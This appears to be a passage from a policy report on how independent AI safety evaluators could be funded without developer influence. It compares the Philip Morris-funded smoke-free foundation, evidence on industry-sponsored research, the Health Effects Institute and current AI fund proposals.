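| 2018 | 80 | 5.2 | 7% |
| 2019 | 80 | 29.9 | 37% |
| 2020 | 45 | 20.4 | 45% |
| 2021 | 40 | 24.2 | 61% |
| 2022 | 17.5 | 23.9 | 136% |
| **Total** | **262.5** | **103.6** | **39%** |

The share passed 100% in 2022 because the foundation was spending money from earlier years. The foundation had said it would support low- and middle-income countries, but grants there added only about $8 million over the five years. Including those grants raises the overall share to 43%. Communications spending fell over the period to $1.2 million in 2022.

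Much less of the money may have reached independent researchers. The deans of several public health schools refused to work with the foundation, the Bangladeshi charity BRAC returned its grant, and the University of Cape Town declined further funding. When the most independent candidates refuse, more of the money goes to people with fewer objections to the funder. Only about one in six grantees in the 2019 return appeared to be based at academic institutions. One of the larger grantees in 2022, which received more than $3.5 million, had a founding director who had worked for British American Tobacco until 2019.

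Philip Morris also paid far less than it had pledged. In 2023 the two sides ended their agreement, and Philip Morris made a final payment of $122.5 million on top of that year's $17.5 million. This brought the total to about $400 million, or 42% of the original pledge.

The foundation rejected its critics' account. Its first president, the former World Health Organization official Derek Yach, wrote in *Building a Foundation to accelerate an end to smoking* (Yach, 2018) that he had begun with the same "deep justifiable distrust" of tobacco companies as the critics, but changed his mind after months of considering evidence, including on less harmful products. He argued that the foundation's bylaws and pledge agreement kept Philip Morris from influencing its work. According to Vaping Post, he repeated after leaving that critics had mischaracterised the foundation's relationship with the company.

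Those documents gave less protection than he suggested. A 2020 amendment changed the promise that the foundation would be "free from influence" to "free from improper influence". According to STOP, a later version gave Philip Morris quarterly oversight of the foundation's spending.

The foundation's critics have their own commitments. STOP is a campaign group funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, and its partners include the research group that runs Tobacco Tactics at the University of Bath, where Legg works. Their analyses are not independent of each other, but the main spending figures come from the foundation's own returns.

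The final payment may have made the foundation more independent, because Philip Morris can no longer threaten to stop paying. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and invested most of its remaining money in bonds, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*.

The AI Safety Fund has awarded a larger share of its money and has always had several funders, but the developers' own association now runs it.

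### Does a sponsor's money change the findings?

The best-known evidence on whether funding biases research comes from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies the manufacturer paid for were 27% more likely than the others to report favourable effectiveness results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies had favourable effectiveness results, for example, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would.

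The manufacturers' studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of research quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So the difference probably arose elsewhere. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a dose that favors its drug or leave disappointing results unpublished. Some of the difference could also be innocent, since companies may avoid expensive trials of drugs they expect to fail.

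An AI developer that sets the scope of an evaluation could similarly choose a model or a risk that was unlikely to produce unfavorable findings. Checking the evaluator's methods would not reveal this.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that dependence makes the problem worse. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is a reason to track how much an AI evaluator depends on developers' money, as well as whether it accepts any.

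### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, shows that companies can help pay for research without controlling it. It studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have traditionally each provided about half of its core funding.

A committee of scientists, rather than either sponsor, selects the studies. A separate committee reviews the finished work and publishes its comments alongside the results. The institute publishes findings whether or not they suit the sponsors.

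Its most famous test came in the 1990s, after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on the studies when it tightened its air standards, and industry groups questioned the results and demanded the data. The institute commissioned a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski to reanalyse both studies, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. Vehicle makers had therefore helped pay for research that supported rules many in industry had opposed.

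The institute's record is encouraging, but one case isn't enough to identify which feature made it work. One likely reason is that its sponsors wanted different things. A regulator and a car company will each complain if the other seems to be getting its way. AI developers compete, but they may all want to avoid findings that lead to stricter rules. A fund financed only by developers would lack those opposing interests, however many of them contributed.

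The institute's pace may also be too slow for AI evaluation. A study of air pollution can take years, while an evaluator may have only days to test a model before release. A pooled fund for AI would probably need to approve evaluators in advance and keep money ready for urgent work.

### Who would collect, choose and pay in AI

Proposals for AI borrow from several of these arrangements, though two of the three below leave important choices open.

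| Proposal | Who supplies the money | Who collects it | Who chooses the evaluators | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund | Mainly developers, with some philanthropy | A fund run by an independent nonprofit | The fund | The fund |
| Anthropic's long-run preference | Several payers, or taxpayers | Unsettled | Unsettled | A pooled fund or a government |
| Hassabis's standards body | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably the body, which might do the testing itself | Unsettled |

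Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out the most detailed plan, in Tech Policy Press. Their model is Germany's TÜV system, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. They want each leading developer to contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. At the top of that range, one company's annual contribution would be more than five times the total the AI Safety Fund has awarded.

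The contribution would rise with a company's spending. But basing it on capital spending would favour developers that rent computing power, because rent is normally an operating cost. A company that built $20 billion of data centres would owe $10 million, while one that rented the same capacity might owe almost nothing. A levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money for a fund run by an independent nonprofit. They cite the Meridian Institute's early management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published. If developers picked the nonprofit, the money would still count as developer-routed. To avoid that, a government or a mixed group of outsiders would have to appoint the people who choose evaluators.

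The plan would rotate evaluators regularly and give them a protected way to report interference. Like the Gujarat trial, it takes both selection and payment away from the company under review. It does not include random assignment or bonuses for accuracy, so the trial's results may not carry over.

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding, but the two could work very differently. If the developers' own association ran the pool, companies would still have a say in who gets the work. A government agency could choose evaluators without involving the companies, though its budget would depend on politicians.

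In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release.

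FINRA collects fees from the firms it supervises and employs its own examiners. If an AI body worked the same way, independent evaluators might get very little of the money. Suppose developers paid the body $100 million a year, and it spent $70 million on its own testers, $20 million on outside evaluators and $10 million on administration. The pass-through share would be 90% if the body itself counted as independent and 20% if it didn't. A body governed by developers would fail even the basic test of independence.

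Elon Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models. Rivals would have the necessary skills and a motive to find faults, but they could agree to test each other leniently. None of the money they spent on this testing would go to independent evaluators.

Funding reform would also do little if developers could ignore evaluators' findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems they find. The Gujarat trial supports her point, since the plants that cut pollution most were those facing serious penalties.

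### Limits of the comparison

The biggest practical obstacle to copying the Gujarat trial in AI is the shortage of evaluators. The trial involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations, most of which specialise. If only two could test a model for biological risks, random assignment would give a developer the one it preferred half the time. Each evaluator would also expect to work with the same developer again soon, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms.

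Re-checks need additional experts. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did not compete with the auditors they checked, but an organisation that could re-check SecureBio's work would probably be one of its rivals. More funding should eventually attract more evaluators, though perhaps slowly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* presents a model in which the cost of writing a useful test question rises faster and faster as AI improves, because fewer people can write one that still challenges the best systems.

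Secrecy makes random assignment harder too. An auditor who measures chimney smoke learns little that a competitor could use, whereas an AI evaluator may see an unreleased model or a new training method. Frequent rotation would give more people access to those secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, so a fund might assign an AI evaluator at random and keep it in place for two or three years.

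Re-checking is easier in AI in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas the smoke an auditor measured disperses and can't be measured again.

But the second team also needs an agreed way to measure the model. In Gujarat, auditors and re-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set numerical limits. AI evaluators have no settled standard for most dangerous capabilities, and two competent teams can get different results because they gave the model different instructions or tools. *The Benchmark Ceiling* represents a model's score $s$ as

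$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is a systematic error, such as a score inflated because the model saw the questions in training, and $\epsilon$ is the random error. $B$ is the test's validity, which falls as models master its questions. If $B$ halves, the random error doubles. Two honest evaluators would then disagree more often, and a Gujarat-style bonus would partly reward luck.

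A bonus could also reward a shared mistake. If both evaluators used a test whose questions had leaked into the model's training data, $\xi$ would shift both scores in the same direction. The evaluators might then agree closely and earn the full bonus even though both were wrong about the model.
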